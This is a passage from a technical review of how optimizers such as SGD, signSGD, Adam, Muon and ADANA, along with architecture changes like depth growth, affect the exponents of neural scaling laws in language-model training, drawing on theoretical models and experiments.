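Experiments don't show a growth rate that high. Compute grew 85-fold between the smallest and largest models in the 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues, so a lead growing at that rate would have at least tripled. Muon's lead over AdamW instead fell from 1.4 to 1.1, and it stayed near 1.4 in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. The difference between the two optimizers in language models therefore can't be that one applies full square-root preconditioning and the other applies none.

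### Where SGD's noise sets the exponent

The calculation so far assumes exact gradients. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) solved the problem for SGD, whose batch gradients are noisy. Their model uses random features, so it receives N random mixtures of the inputs instead of the first N directions. Later work on other optimizers mostly builds on this version.

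Their loss has four terms. Two are the ones above, t^(−ω) from unfinished training and a limit set by model size. The third comes from the random mixing, which smears some of the important directions over many slow ones. The fourth is SGD's own noise, which falls as t^(−(2−1/a)). For a above 1, this is slower than t^(−ω) exactly when b > a, that is, when the target depends mainly on the common directions. Which terms matter at the best model size depends on a and b:

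- For b < 1, only the first two matter, and the compute exponent is aω/(a+1) as before.
- For b between 1 and a, the random mixing limits progress.
- For b > a, the noise dominates. The compute exponent is 1 − 1/(2a), regardless of the target, and the best model size grows as the square root of compute.

For a below 1 and b above 1, noise also affects the result. Paquette and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has little or no effect on the exponent where noise doesn't matter. But they compared SGD with noiseless gradient descent, so their comparison doesn't show what a preconditioner would do. DANA, a form of momentum that lengthens during training, can steepen the curve in part of that region.

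With a = b = 1.4, the measured compute exponent was 0.648, against a predicted 0.643. In other cases, the exponents were still drifting at the largest model sizes that a day of computing on an A100 GPU allowed.

### SignSGD is steeper until the learning rate adapts

SignSGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the gradient's sign to choose the direction. Theorists use it as a stand-in for Adam, which reduces to signSGD when its running averages are turned off. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) derives a four-term scaling law for signSGD on the same random-features model. The model-size term is identical to SGD's, but the terms for unfinished training fall faster.

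The reason is that signSGD's steps don't shrink as the gradient does. Compared with gradient descent, its effective learning rate is η/√L, which rises as the loss falls. Let τ be the training time that gradient descent would have needed, so that L = τ^(−ω). Then τ grows at the rate η·τ^(ω/2), and solving for the loss gives

L ∝ (η·t)^(−2ω/(2−ω)).

In the example, the exponent in steps rises from 0.8 to 1.33.

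However, steps that never shrink also leave noise, which adds a loss proportional to η² that more steps don't remove. To reach a target loss ε, a developer has to lower η in proportion to √ε. Putting that into the formula gives ε = (√ε·t)^(−2ω/(2−ω)), and solving for ε gives ε ∝ t^(−ω), so the exponent is 0.8 again.

Kim and colleagues find the same cancellation in their compute-optimal results, where the learning rate falls as a power of model size and they choose the best power. SignSGD and SGD have the same compute exponent wherever SGD's noise is not the bottleneck, 0.48 in the example. In most of the region where SGD's noise is the bottleneck, signSGD has the larger exponent. For a = 1.5 and b = 2, its exponent is 0.71 and SGD's is 0.67, enough to double the compute multiplier over five orders of magnitude of compute.

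The learning-rate schedule can also change the exponent slightly. Kim and colleagues found that holding the rate steady and lowering it near the end of training helps signSGD when the spectrum is steep and the target depends strongly on rare directions. For a = 1.5 and b = 0.1, this schedule raises the compute exponent in their bound from 0.240 to 0.247. They conjecture that Adam follows the same scaling law as signSGD when its average of squared gradients has a long memory. Their simulations with Adam agree, but the derivation is heuristic.

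Scaling every SGD step to a fixed length steepens the loss curve even more, but only temporarily. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that for ω below 1, the exponent in steps becomes 2ω/(1−ω), which is 8 in the example. But as gradients shrink, the effective learning rate grows until it reaches the limit at which the first direction becomes unstable, or until the noise or the model's size stops it. From then on, the method behaves like SGD with a constant learning rate. In experiments with linearized image classifiers, the loss fell quickly at first, then its slope returned toward SGD's. A researcher who fitted only the early part would report a better exponent, even though the lasting benefit is only a head start.

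### Idealized Muon needs a large batch

Muon's advantage comes partly from the direction of its steps, not only their length. *Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall et al., 2026) analyzes Muon on a least-squares problem whose unknown is an N × N matrix. Each example contributes a rank-one gradient, as in a layer of a real network. When the batch is large compared with N, Muon's average update in direction i is proportional to √λ_i, whereas gradient descent's is proportional to λ_i. Discarding the singular values, as Muon does, therefore amounts to square-root preconditioning.

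This advantage remains when the learning rate is retuned. Paquette and colleagues set the learning rate separately for each target loss, so that both optimizers would eventually settle at the same level. The loss then falls as t^(−2ω) for Muon and t^(−ω) for signSGD, with a maximum exponent of 2 for both. In one test case, with a = 1.5, b = 0.7, N = 1,024 and a batch of 2,048, signSGD is faster for high target losses, but each tenfold reduction in the target loss multiplies Muon's speed relative to signSGD by about 4. This ratio stops growing at a loss of around N^(−1.2), or 0.0002, where both optimizers have learned all the directions the matrix contains.

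The comparison depends on whether the directions line up with individual weights. If each direction corresponds to its own weights, signSGD rescales them much as Muon does and gets the same square-root preconditioning. Paquette and colleagues assumed a random orientation, in which signSGD gets no such preconditioning. AdamW on a real network is probably somewhere in between, so Muon's advantage would be smaller than in the model. On data with no preferred directions, the two optimizers' speeds differ by at most a factor of 2. For flat spectra (a below 1), Muon never has an advantage.

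Batch size has a more direct effect on the exponent. Momentum averages recent gradients, which makes the effective batch

B_eff = B·(1+m)/(1−m),

where B is the actual batch and m the momentum coefficient. At m = 0.9 the effective batch is 19 times the actual one. If B_eff is much smaller than N and a is above 1, Muon evens out only about the first B_eff directions. Without momentum, the rest learn at the rate of ordinary gradient descent. The curve should then be steep until Muon has learned those first directions and return to gradient descent's slope afterward. A developer who widens a model without enlarging the batch could therefore see a gain in slope turn into a constant factor.

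*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports an even larger difference. The task is to store groups of associations whose frequencies fall as a power law, i^(−c). The loss under gradient descent falls no faster than T^(−(1−1/c)) in the number of steps T, while Muon's falls at least as fast as T^(−2), up to logarithmic factors. For c = 2, the exponent is 1/2 for gradient descent and 2 for Muon. The baseline is again gradient descent rather than Adam, and Muon's learning rate depends on the planned length of the run.

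### Feature learning changes the exponent on hard tasks

All the least-squares models train only the weights on top of fixed features. In a real network, the features change during training. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds this to the random-features model by letting a second layer learn too, at an adjustable speed. Setting that speed to zero gives the earlier results.

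Feature learning steepens the curve only for so-called hard tasks, those with b < 1 in the notation above, whose squared target coefficients sum to infinity. The exponent in steps rises from ω to 2ω/(1+ω) because the network keeps enlarging the features the task requires, which speeds up training. The proportional gain is greatest when ω is small: 0.2 becomes 0.33, while 0.8 becomes only 0.89. For a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, the compute exponent rises from 0.48 to 0.51. On easier tasks, feature learning lowers the loss without changing the exponent.

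Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on nonlinear networks. It predicted the exponents well for functions on a circle and for a large set of artificial handwritten digits. On a set of 5 million small images, the loss followed the prediction at first and then fell faster. In these experiments, the initialization and the relative learning rates of the layers control how much the features change. Both are part of the training recipe, so a recipe can change the exponent even if the optimizer stays the same. Modern language models already learn features, however, so they already have this gain. Bordelon and colleagues used only SGD and the squared loss, so their results don't show whether a preconditioner adds to the effect or partly duplicates it.

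### Ramani and Jain's measured exponents

Ramani and Jain tested for the effect in simulations. Their model has a trainable layer on top of 25 to 5,000 fixed random features. They varied the steepness of the spectrum through a spectral exponent s, where a = 1 + s, and took s = 1.0 as typical of natural language. They used preconditioners in place of real optimizers. Dividing each feature's gradient by that feature's typical size stood in for AdamW, and square-root preconditioning stood in for Muon. The full natural gradient, which has p = 1, goes directly to the best solution.

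At s = 1.0, the loss fell with model size with these exponents:

| Method | Exponent in model size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| AdamW proxy | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| Muon proxy | 0.31 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.34 |

The Muon proxy's exponent is nearly twice the AdamW proxy's, and the gap shrinks for flatter spectra. At s = 0.25 the exponents are 0.35 and 0.30, with overlapping intervals.

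The main problem is that every iterative method ran for 2,000 steps at every model size. Larger models have more slow directions and need more steps, so gradient descent ended further from the best possible loss as the models grew. Its loss was almost the best possible for the smallest model but 86% above it for the largest, which had 5,000 features. Because the fit covers a 25-fold range of model sizes, this growing gap lowers the slope by ln(1.86)/ln(25), or about 0.19, which is the whole difference in slope between gradient descent and the natural gradient. Given enough steps, all the methods that converge would reach the same solution and have the same exponent.

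Ramani and Jain acknowledge that they measured scaling at a finite training budget, which they describe as the relevant regime. Their result shows that preconditioning helps more when training is too short for the model. But language-model developers train larger models for longer, so an exponent measured at a fixed number of steps is neither the parameter exponent α nor the compute exponent γ.

Two other problems weaken the comparison with AdamW. The features are random and statistically alike, so rescaling each one separately can't do much, and the AdamW proxy resembles gradient descent almost by construction. The intervals for those two methods also overlap heavily, and a straight line fits neither well. The paper's text gives an R² (the share of variation that the fitted line explains) above 0.95 for everything except sign descent, but its table lists 0.81 for gradient descent and 0.88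 for the AdamW proxy at s = 1.0.

### Muon uses added width differently

One optimizer-dependent exponent does appear in real transformers, but it isn't an exponent of the loss. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, trained models of about 160 million parameters and varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They then measured how many independent directions the activations in those layers use. If the activations' covariance has eigenvalues v_i, this effective rank is

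R = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i².

The effective rank R equals the full width when all directions vary equally and 1 when a single direction carries all the variation. For rare tokens, R grew in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width therefore raised R by about 36% with AdamW and doubled it with Muon. At 350 million parameters, the exponents were 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon.

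Jha and Reagen's experiments are evidence against the conclusion that Muon makes better use of larger models and so must have a better loss exponent. They trained AdamW for twice as long, until its loss matched that of a low-rank version of Dion, another optimizer that orthogonalizes its updates. The rank exponent over all tokens was then 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion. AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 halfway through training, so it fell while the model was still improving.

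Rank counts the directions that vary but doesn't measure how much each one helps predict the next token. An added direction may carry information that the model already has elsewhere, or none that affects the loss. Without a law that connects rank to loss, a rank exponent of 1 is compatible with any loss exponent. The measurements are consistent with Muon strengthening weak directions, and they might matter for abilities that the average loss barely reflects.

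### A softmax layer with the same exponent for every optimizer

A softmax in a language model's last layer turns scores into probabilities, and training minimizes a loss on those probabilities rather than a squared error. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) model only this layer in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*. They train a matrix W, with 32 inputs and 128 classes, to reproduce the labels of a fixed teacher matrix, using each example once. The labels are hard, meaning that each one assigns all the probability to a single class.

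Because the labels are certain, the scores must keep growing to match them, so the length ‖W‖ of the weights keeps increasing. Lee and colleagues split the loss into two parts. The radial loss is the loss that would remain if W kept its current length but pointed exactly in the teacher's direction. The tangential loss is the rest, and it comes from misalignment between W and the teacher, which the noise in each batch keeps renewing.

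The radial loss is proportional to 1/‖W‖, because only examples within a distance of about 1/‖W‖ of a boundary between classes remain uncertain. The magnitude of its slope with respect to ‖W‖ is proportional to 1/‖W‖², so SGD increases ‖W‖ at a rate proportional to 1/‖W‖². As a result, ‖W‖³ grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and the radial loss falls as t^(−1/3). This derivation of the one-third exponent does not involve a spectrum.

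Other optimizers change this rate. The measured exponents for the radial and tangential losses are α_r = 0.35 and α_t = 0.33 with SGD, and 0.48 and 0.08 with Adam. Adam lengthens the weights faster as its gradients shrink, but it also keeps adding misalignment, so its total loss doesn't follow a single power law at a fixed learning rate.

Suppose an optimizer's steps grow as ‖W‖^q relative to SGD's. If the two parts of the loss don't affect each other, then at a fixed batch size

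L_r ∝ (η·t)^(−1/(3−q)) and L_t ∝ η^(2/(3−q))·t^(−(1−q)/(3−q)).

Reading off the exponents in t gives the sum rule

2α_r + α_t = 1

for every q. A higher learning rate lowers the radial loss and raises the tangential loss, so the best rate keeps the two in a fixed proportion. Setting them proportional gives η ∝ t^(−q/3), and with that learning rate both parts fall as t^(−1/3). The optimizer's q has dropped out. Since each step uses the same number of fresh examples, the tuned loss falls as D^(−1/3) in the number of training examples D. As with signSGD, retuning takes back what the optimizer gained at a fixed learning rate.

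Lee and colleagues tested seven optimizers: SGD, Adam, Muon, signSGD and three intermediates between SGD and Adam. All seven satisfied the sum rule to within a few percent. The tuned data exponent was 0.341 for both SGD and Adam, and within 2.5% of one third for six of the seven. SignSGD reached one third only when the batch size was tuned along with the learning rate. The theory also predicts the tangential share of the loss at the best learning rate. For SGD, the predicted share is 0.30 after correcting for the interaction of the two parts, and the measured share was 0.296.

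Constant factors could still be large. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the loss by 30 to 60% without changing the exponent. At an exponent of one third, getting the same reduction from more data would take roughly 3 to 16 times as many examples. The exception was a schedule that ended at zero and had no limit on its highest learning rate, which could increase the exponent, but instability would prevent rates that high in large networks.

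### Why the models disagree

Part of the conflict disappears when the exponents refer to the same thing:

| Study | Loss | What is held fixed or retuned | Exponent in | Does the optimizer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramani and Jain | squared | 2,000 steps at every size | model size | yes |
| Kim and colleagues | squared | fixed learning rate | steps | yes |
| Kim and colleagues | squared | learning rate and model size retuned | compute | mostly where SGD's noise dominates |
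| Paquette and colleagues (2026) | squared | learning rate retuned for each target | steps | yes, Muon's is up to twice signSGD's |
| Lee and colleagues | softmax | fixed learning rate | steps | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | softmax | learning rate and batch size retuned | examples | no |

With fixed settings, the optimizer changes the exponent under either loss. But scaling laws for language models describe well-tuned runs, so the results with retuned settings are the relevant ones. Among these, the main disagreement is between the result for idealized Muon under the squared loss and the results for all optimizers under the softmax loss.

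The two models have different bottlenecks. In least squares, progress is slow because rare directions have small gradients, and Muon can enlarge those without enlarging the common ones. In the softmax layer, progress is slow because the scores have to keep growing while the gradient shrinks. An optimizer can speed this up only by taking larger steps, which cause the same misalignment whichever optimizer is used. A skewed input spectrum doesn't remove that bottleneck. When Lee and colleagues gave the inputs a power-law spectrum, the tuned exponent was still one third, though reaching it took more data when the inputs were strongly skewed.

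The number of training steps is proportional to the number of examples only when the batch size is constant. Muon's steeper curve requires a batch size that grows with the width of the matrix, so some of its reduction in steps could come with an increase in examples.

Neither model is close to a full language model. The softmax layer uses the same loss as a language model, and its exponent of one third lies between the two estimates of Chinchilla's token exponent, 0.28 and 0.37. Its best learning rate for Muon grows as batch size to the power 0.57, close to the 0.56 measured in language models. But the best learning rate falls more slowly with the amount of data than in practice. The softmax model also has no hidden layers, and Lee and colleagues didn't use weight decay, which would limit the growth of the weights.

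Hard labels are probably the most questionable assumption. The next word is usually uncertain, so the best scores are finite and the weights eventually stop growing. In that case, Lee and colleagues expect the one-third law to hold only over an intermediate range. Close to a finite optimum, the softmax loss is approximately quadratic, so the least-squares analysis applies again and the preconditioner may matter. Language models may well be in both situations at once, with some predictions still sharpening and others already close to their optimum. If the loss is a sum of two such parts, the part that falls more slowly eventually dominates and sets the exponent.

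So far the experiments look more like the softmax result, since none has found that Muon's lead over a carefully tuned AdamW grows with model size. For a more specific test, Ramani and Jain propose training models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with AdamW and Muon, once on ordinary web text and once on a version processed to flatten its spectrum. They estimate that this would take 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but the 6ND formula gives a figure closer to 10^21. The benchmarks already cover, in effect, the half on ordinary text. The half on flattened text would still be informative, because a smaller lead there would mean that the spectrum explains Muon's advantage, even if that advantage is only a constant factor.

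## Momentum that lengthens during training

The best evidence that an optimizer can steepen a language model's loss curve concerns momentum, the running average of past gradients that most optimizers use. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) tested an optimizer that averages over a longer stretch of training as the run proceeds. The longer they trained, the better it did relative to AdamW. But they measured this gain on models of fixed size, and there are reasons to doubt that it carries over fully when models grow too.

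### Why a fixed window may be too short

Momentum replaces the current gradient g_t with the average

m_t = β·m_(t−1) + (1−β)·g_t.

A gradient from k steps ago has weight (1−β)·β^k, so most of the average comes from about the last 1/(1−β) steps. This effective window is 10 steps for β = 0.9, AdamW's usual value, and 50 steps for β = 0.98.

The weights barely change over 10 or 50 steps of a long run, so a fixed momentum window does little more than spread the effect of each gradient over several steps. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* that, for the random-features model, SGD with fixed momentum has the same scaling exponents as plain SGD, and that a higher learning rate would give the same speed-up as the momentum.

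Late in training, the remaining errors lie mostly in directions with weak gradients, which a longer momentum window may help detect. Suppose the useful part of the gradient in one direction is 30 times smaller than the noise from a single batch. Averaging n gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the useful part equals the noise only after about 900 steps, far more than a 50-step window covers. Early in training, however, gradients change so quickly that a 900-step average would consist mostly of outdated ones. A window that grows during training can suit both stages.

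### The DANA schedule and its clock

The method that Ferbach and colleagues proposed is DANA, short for dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration. In a slightly simplified form, its two steps are

m_t = (1 − δ/(δ+t))·m_(t−1) + δ/(δ+t)·g_t

W ← W − η·(g_t + t^(1−κ)·m_t).

With δ = 8, the window at step t is about t/8 steps long. In Nesterov's classical method, the factor in front of the average grows in proportion to t. The noise in each batch then keeps moving the weights for a long time, and the method diverges when gradients are noisy. DANA multiplies the factor by t^(−κ), making it proportional to t^(1−κ).

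To see how much faster this is, take a slow direction with variance λ in which the error e has hardly changed yet. The gradient in this direction is about λ·e at every step, and so is the average. Plain SGD moves the weight by η·λ·e per step, which adds up to η·λ·e·t after t steps. DANA's momentum term moves it by η·λ·e·s^(1−κ) at step s, which adds up to

η·λ·e·t^(2−κ)/(2−κ).

Taking t steps of DANA reduces the loss about as much as taking t^(2−κ) steps of SGD, so a loss that falls as t^(−ω) under SGD falls as t^(−(2−κ)ω) under DANA. Ferbach and colleagues derive the same relation between step counts from differential equations for the whole loss curve.

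A smaller κ speeds up training, but noise limits how small it can be. The largest constant momentum step that keeps a model with d parameters stable is proportional to 1/d. After t steps, however, training has reached only some of the d directions, about t^(1/a) of them if the variances fall as i^(−a). Replacing d with this number gives κ = 1/a. Below that value the method diverges, and at κ = 1 it is no better than SGD. In the earlier example with a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, the best κ is 0.67, which raises the exponent in steps from 0.8 to 1.07 and the compute exponent from 0.48 to 0.56. The method requires a > 1.

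Ferbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in two-layer recurrent networks trained on web text. Training diverged for κ below 0.6. For κ between 0.6 and 0.9, the compute-optimal exponent was higher than SGD's, with the best result at 0.7. At κ = 1 the exponents were equal. But the theory doesn't cover Adam-type optimizers, which developers use instead of SGD to train language models.

### ADANA, the Adam-style version

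*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) combines DANA with Adam. The resulting optimizer, ADANA, keeps a long average of the gradients and a running average of the squared gradients, both over the same growing window. It divides the gradient and its long average by the square root of the squared-gradient average.

ADANA also changes weight decay, which is another kind of memory. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction r, the effect of an update mostly fades after 1/r steps. ADANA lowers r roughly as 1/t, where t is the training step, so the weights also retain updates for longer as training goes on. This is called log-time weight decay because the period over which updates are retained has a constant length on a logarithmic time scale.

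The long average makes the optimizer more fragile. Without damping, training was unstable, and without the separate g_t term, the results were worse than AdamW's. A fixed window of 1,000 steps for the squared gradients worked in small models, but a run with about 2 billion parameters diverged. Rare words also pose a risk because their embeddings receive gradients only occasionally. Ferbach and colleagues prove that ADANA can diverge under such sparse updates and offer a variant that tracks how often each weight receives an update.

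They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 65,536 tokens. They searched for each optimizer's best learning rate on models of up to 664 million parameters and extrapolated it to the larger ones. The best κ was 0.85. ADANA beat AdamW at every size, and its compute multiplier rose with model size to about 1.4, while Muon's advantage shrank. Log-time weight decay alone improved AdamW by about 10%.

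The fitted curves hardly show a higher exponent for ADANA than for AdamW, although a multiplier that rises with scale suggests one. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted the losses with two power-law terms and a common floor, the exponent that governs large scales was 0.030 for both optimizers. They describe the gain as a vertical shift of the curve. With a single power law, the exponents are 0.074 for AdamW and 0.075 for ADANA, which would imply a multiplier that grows from about 1.2 to 1.4 over four orders of magnitude in compute. But AdamW's exponent alone ranges from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on how high a floor the fit allows, so a difference of 0.001 is weak evidence of a higher exponent.

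The learning-rate schedule may also explain part of the gain. Ferbach and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, whereas many developers lower it to zero. Everett and Qiu compared both schedules on a model with 51 million parameters. Log-time weight decay improved AdamW's loss over ordinary weight decay of the same total strength by 0.032 nats when the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, but by only 0.001 nats when it fell to zero.

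### Training far past the compute-optimal length

Developers often train a model on many more tokens than is compute-optimal, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Everett and Qiu therefore varied the length of training. They trained AdamW, Muon, SOAP and ADANA on web text in batches of about 0.5 million tokens, and swept the learning rate separately for every optimizer, model size and training length. They expressed length as an overtraining factor, where 1 means 20 tokens per parameter. The longest run, at a factor of 256, trained a 51M-parameter model on 261 billion tokens, or about 5,000 per parameter.

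The best values of several settings differ between short and long runs. Linear learning rate decay worked best for all four optimizers at an overtraining factor of 1, but cosine decay was better at factors of 8 and 32. The best weight decay coefficient grew roughly as the square root of the overtraining factor. Everett and Qiu used cosine decay and the square-root rule in their main comparison.

They also changed ADANA's behavior at the end of training. Its window is longest just when the learning rate approaches zero, so the average still contains many gradients from a time when the optimizer was taking much larger steps. Their remedy, momentum cooldown, limits the window to

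η_t/(η_t − η_(t+1)),

the number of steps in which the learning rate would reach zero if it kept falling at its current speed. With a cosine schedule and δ = 8, the limit takes effect after about 80% of the run and then shortens the window to roughly half the remaining steps. At a factor of 8 on the 51M model, cooldown lowered ADANA's loss by 0.0115 nats. Applied to AdamW's average of gradients, it gained only 0.0023.

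Everett and Qiu calculated the overtraining factor at which AdamW would reach ADANA's loss. On log-log axes, a slope of 1 means a constant token multiplier, and a steeper slope means ADANA's advantage grows with the length of training. With κ = 0.85, DANA's clock predicts a slope of 2 − 0.85 = 1.15.

| Parameters | Longest run (overtraining factor) | Slope, ordinary weight decay | Slope, log-time weight decay and cooldown | Implied growth of the advantage in the last case |
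|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51M | 256 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 3.0× |
| 124M | 32 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.7× |
| 253M | 8 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.4× |

At a slope of 1.15, the token multiplier is proportional to the overtraining factor raised to the power 0.15. Training on 100 times as many tokens therefore doubles the multiplier, since 100^0.15 ≈ 2.0.

By contrast, Muon and SOAP showed no clear trend over most of the range. Muon's token multiplier over AdamW stayed between 1.4 and 1.7, and SOAP's between 1.3 and 1.7. This resembles the constant 1.4× that Qiu and colleagues found across model sizes. SOAP's advantage may grow in very long runs, since its multiplier reached about 1.9 at a factor of 128 on the 51M model.

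ADANA's advantage grows with longer training, but Muon and SOAP were clearly better choices near the compute-optimal length. At an overtraining factor of 2, even the version of ADANA with cooldown had only 0.59 to 0.63 of Muon's token efficiency and 0.63 to 0.69 of SOAP's. If Muon's lead over AdamW is constant, ADANA has to improve by a factor of about 1.64 to catch up with Muon. At a slope of 1.15, that takes 27 times as many tokens, so ADANA would catch up at an overtraining factor of about 54, or some 1,100 tokens per parameter. At a slope of 1.20, it would catch up at a factor of about 24. In the experiments, ADANA passed Muon and came close to SOAP only in the longest runs.

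A developer might be able to combine a growing window with a matrix preconditioner, because they change different parts of the update. Ferbach and colleagues expect Muon to benefit from log-time schedules too, but they haven't tested this. Everett and Qiu tried a related version that rescales each gradient before adding it to the long average. With ordinary weight decay, it kept most of ADANA's gain, so the benefit of the growing window doesn't seem to depend on one particular order of operations.

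### Is the exponent really higher?

A slope above 1 could arise just because AdamW's settings became less suitable as the runs got longer. In the main comparison, AdamW averaged squared gradients over a fixed window of 50 steps. To test this explanation, Everett and Qiu retuned both the window and the learning rate for each training length on the 51M model. The best window grew from 20 steps at a factor of 1 to 1,280 steps at a factor of 128, where retuning lowered the loss by 0.0033 nats. Even with this retuning, ADANA kept gaining on AdamW as training got longer.

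This rules out the most obvious flaw in the baseline, but not every flaw. They kept AdamW's gradient window at 10 steps (β = 0.9), the window that ADANA lengthens most directly. Retuning that window for Muon gained 0.0036 nats at a factor of 128, so it would probably not help AdamW much either. ADANA also received more attention than its rivals, since Everett and Qiu never tried cooldown with Muon or SOAP.

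The token multiplier would also grow if ADANA's loss approached a lower limit than AdamW's at each model size, even if their token exponents were equal. Everett and Qiu fixed the difference between the two limits at a series of values and refitted the other constants each time. With log-time weight decay and cooldown, ADANA's token exponent was higher than AdamW's for every difference compatible with the data, including those where AdamW had the lower limit. This is better evidence than a single pair of fitted exponents, but it still depends on the form of the scaling law. They also trained each configuration with only one random seed, so the range of compatible differences isn't a true confidence interval.

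The longest runs affect the slope most, but the comparison is least certain for them. ADANA's loss in these runs is lower than that of any AdamW run, so the number of tokens AdamW would need to match it has to be extrapolated from AdamW's fitted curve. Close to the curve's limit, a small error in the limit changes this number greatly. When Everett and Qiu left out the longest runs and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was about 0.006 nats, nearly twice what AdamW had gained from its retuned window. At 253M parameters, the whole measured range is only 8-fold, and a slope of 1.15 raises the advantage by a factor of less than 1.4 over that range.

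The close match with the predicted 1.15 is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. The theory compares DANA with SGD on a squared loss, while the experiment compares ADANA with AdamW on language. The experiment also uses log-time weight decay and cooldown, which aren't part of the prediction, and without them the slopes of the two larger models are only 1.06 and 1.03. Everett and Qiu call the prediction a reference point and don't claim that the theory carries over unchanged. Changing κ would test the prediction more directly. If the clock explains the slope, κ = 0.75 should give a slope of about 1.25, as long as training stays stable. Replication by other researchers would also help, since Everett is an author of all three papers.

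The evidence for a higher token exponent at fixed model size is fairly good for the 51M model and suggestive for the other two.

### From longer training to larger models

A higher token exponent at fixed model size doesn't guarantee a higher compute exponent. Model size and training data grow together along the compute-optimal curve, so the effect on the compute exponent depends on whether ADANA's advantage varies with the number of steps or with the overtraining factor.

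If ADANA's advantage depends on the number of steps, as the derivation of the clock suggests, then at a constant batch size the multiplier is higher for larger compute-optimal runs, because they take more steps. A slope of 1.15 would then raise the token exponent β by 15%, from 0.366 to 0.421 with the refitted Chinchilla values. The compute exponent would rise from 0.178 to 0.190, enough to double the compute multiplier over five orders of magnitude of compute. If the advantage instead depends only on the overtraining factor, which is always 1 for compute-optimal runs, it would be the same for all of them, and ADANA would improve only the constant factor.

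The published numbers are closer to the second case. At an overtraining factor of 2, the 253M model takes five times as many steps as the 51M model. If the gain depended on the number of steps, ADANA's efficiency relative to Muon would rise by a factor of 5^0.15, or about 27%, provided that Muon's lead over AdamW doesn't change with size. But the ratios for all three models lie between 0.59 and 0.63, a spread of only 7%.

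In the compute-optimal runs of Ferbach and colleagues, the number of steps rose 57-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The clock predicts that the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.8 over that range. ADANA was already ahead of AdamW at the smallest size, and its multiplier reached about 1.4 at the largest, so the actual factor was below 1.4. The advantage may grow along the compute-optimal curve, but more slowly than when a small model trains for longer.

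Larger batches could reduce the growth further. For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the momentum term's contribution relative to SGD's grows as the number of steps to the power 1−κ. Everett and Qiu varied the batch from 32 to 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens on the 51M model at an overtraining factor of 8. ADANA's loss began to rise at 64 sequences, while AdamW's stayed nearly flat up to about 256. The NVIDIA experiments with Muon and SOAP used a baseline batch of 25 million tokens, about 48 times that of Everett and Qiu's main comparison. Under the clock formula, a batch that large would reduce the momentum term's relative contribution by a factor of 48^0.15, or about 1.8.

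Retuning might recover some of this loss. Gradients from larger batches are less noisy, so the momentum term needs less damping. In the ADANA experiments of Ferbach and colleagues, κ = 0.75 worked better than 0.85 once the batch was eight times as large. Everett and Qiu found that the best weight for the momentum term grew roughly in proportion to the batch size. Neither paper gives a tested rule for choosing these settings at the batch sizes used in large training runs.

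## Model growth, mixtures of experts and reinforcement-learning recipes

ADANA's advantage over AdamW grew mainly when a small model trained for longer. Chen and colleagues found architecture changes whose advantage grows along the compute-optimal curve, where model size and data increase together. The largest gain came from a model that starts shallow and becomes deeper partway through training. Mixture-of-experts models have a bigger advantage over ordinary transformers, but studies disagree on whether that advantage grows. In reinforcement learning, a recipe can also change the best performance achievable with any amount of compute.

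### Prelude, core and coda

Chen and colleagues divide a transformer's blocks into three parts of roughly equal size. The prelude turns the input into a vector e at each position, the core processes it one or more times, and the coda produces the prediction. A small model might have two blocks in the prelude and three each in the core and coda. If its core runs twice, each token passes through 11 blocks. The two passes can share one set of weights (tied) or have separate weights (untied).

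In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to a running sum. This sum gets larger with depth, so later blocks change it by a smaller and smaller fraction. The boundary operator counteracts this. Before each core pass and before the coda, it replaces the running sum h with

Norm(h) + α·e,

where Norm rescales h to a standard size and α is an adjustable weight. Later blocks then have as much influence as earlier ones, and every pass has direct access to the prelude's output. The operator adds very little computation.

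Model growth increases a model's depth during training. The untied version starts with two core passes. Partway through, the researchers copy the trained cores to make four, which then learn separately, raising the depth from 11 blocks to 17 in the example. Each token takes less compute to process before the copying, so the model can train on more tokens with the same compute budget. In the tied version, the same core runs four times instead of two.

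### Which changes steepen the curve

Chen and colleagues trained seven or eight sizes of each variant on FineWeb, with budgets up to about 10^20 FLOP. The table gives compute multipliers relative to a standard transformer. The values for tied models at 10^18 FLOP, and for two tied passes at 10^20 FLOP, are derived from the published ratios between tied and untied models.

| Variant | 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP |
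|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator, one core pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two tied passes | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Boundary operator, two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growth from two to four tied passes | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growth from two to four untied passes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

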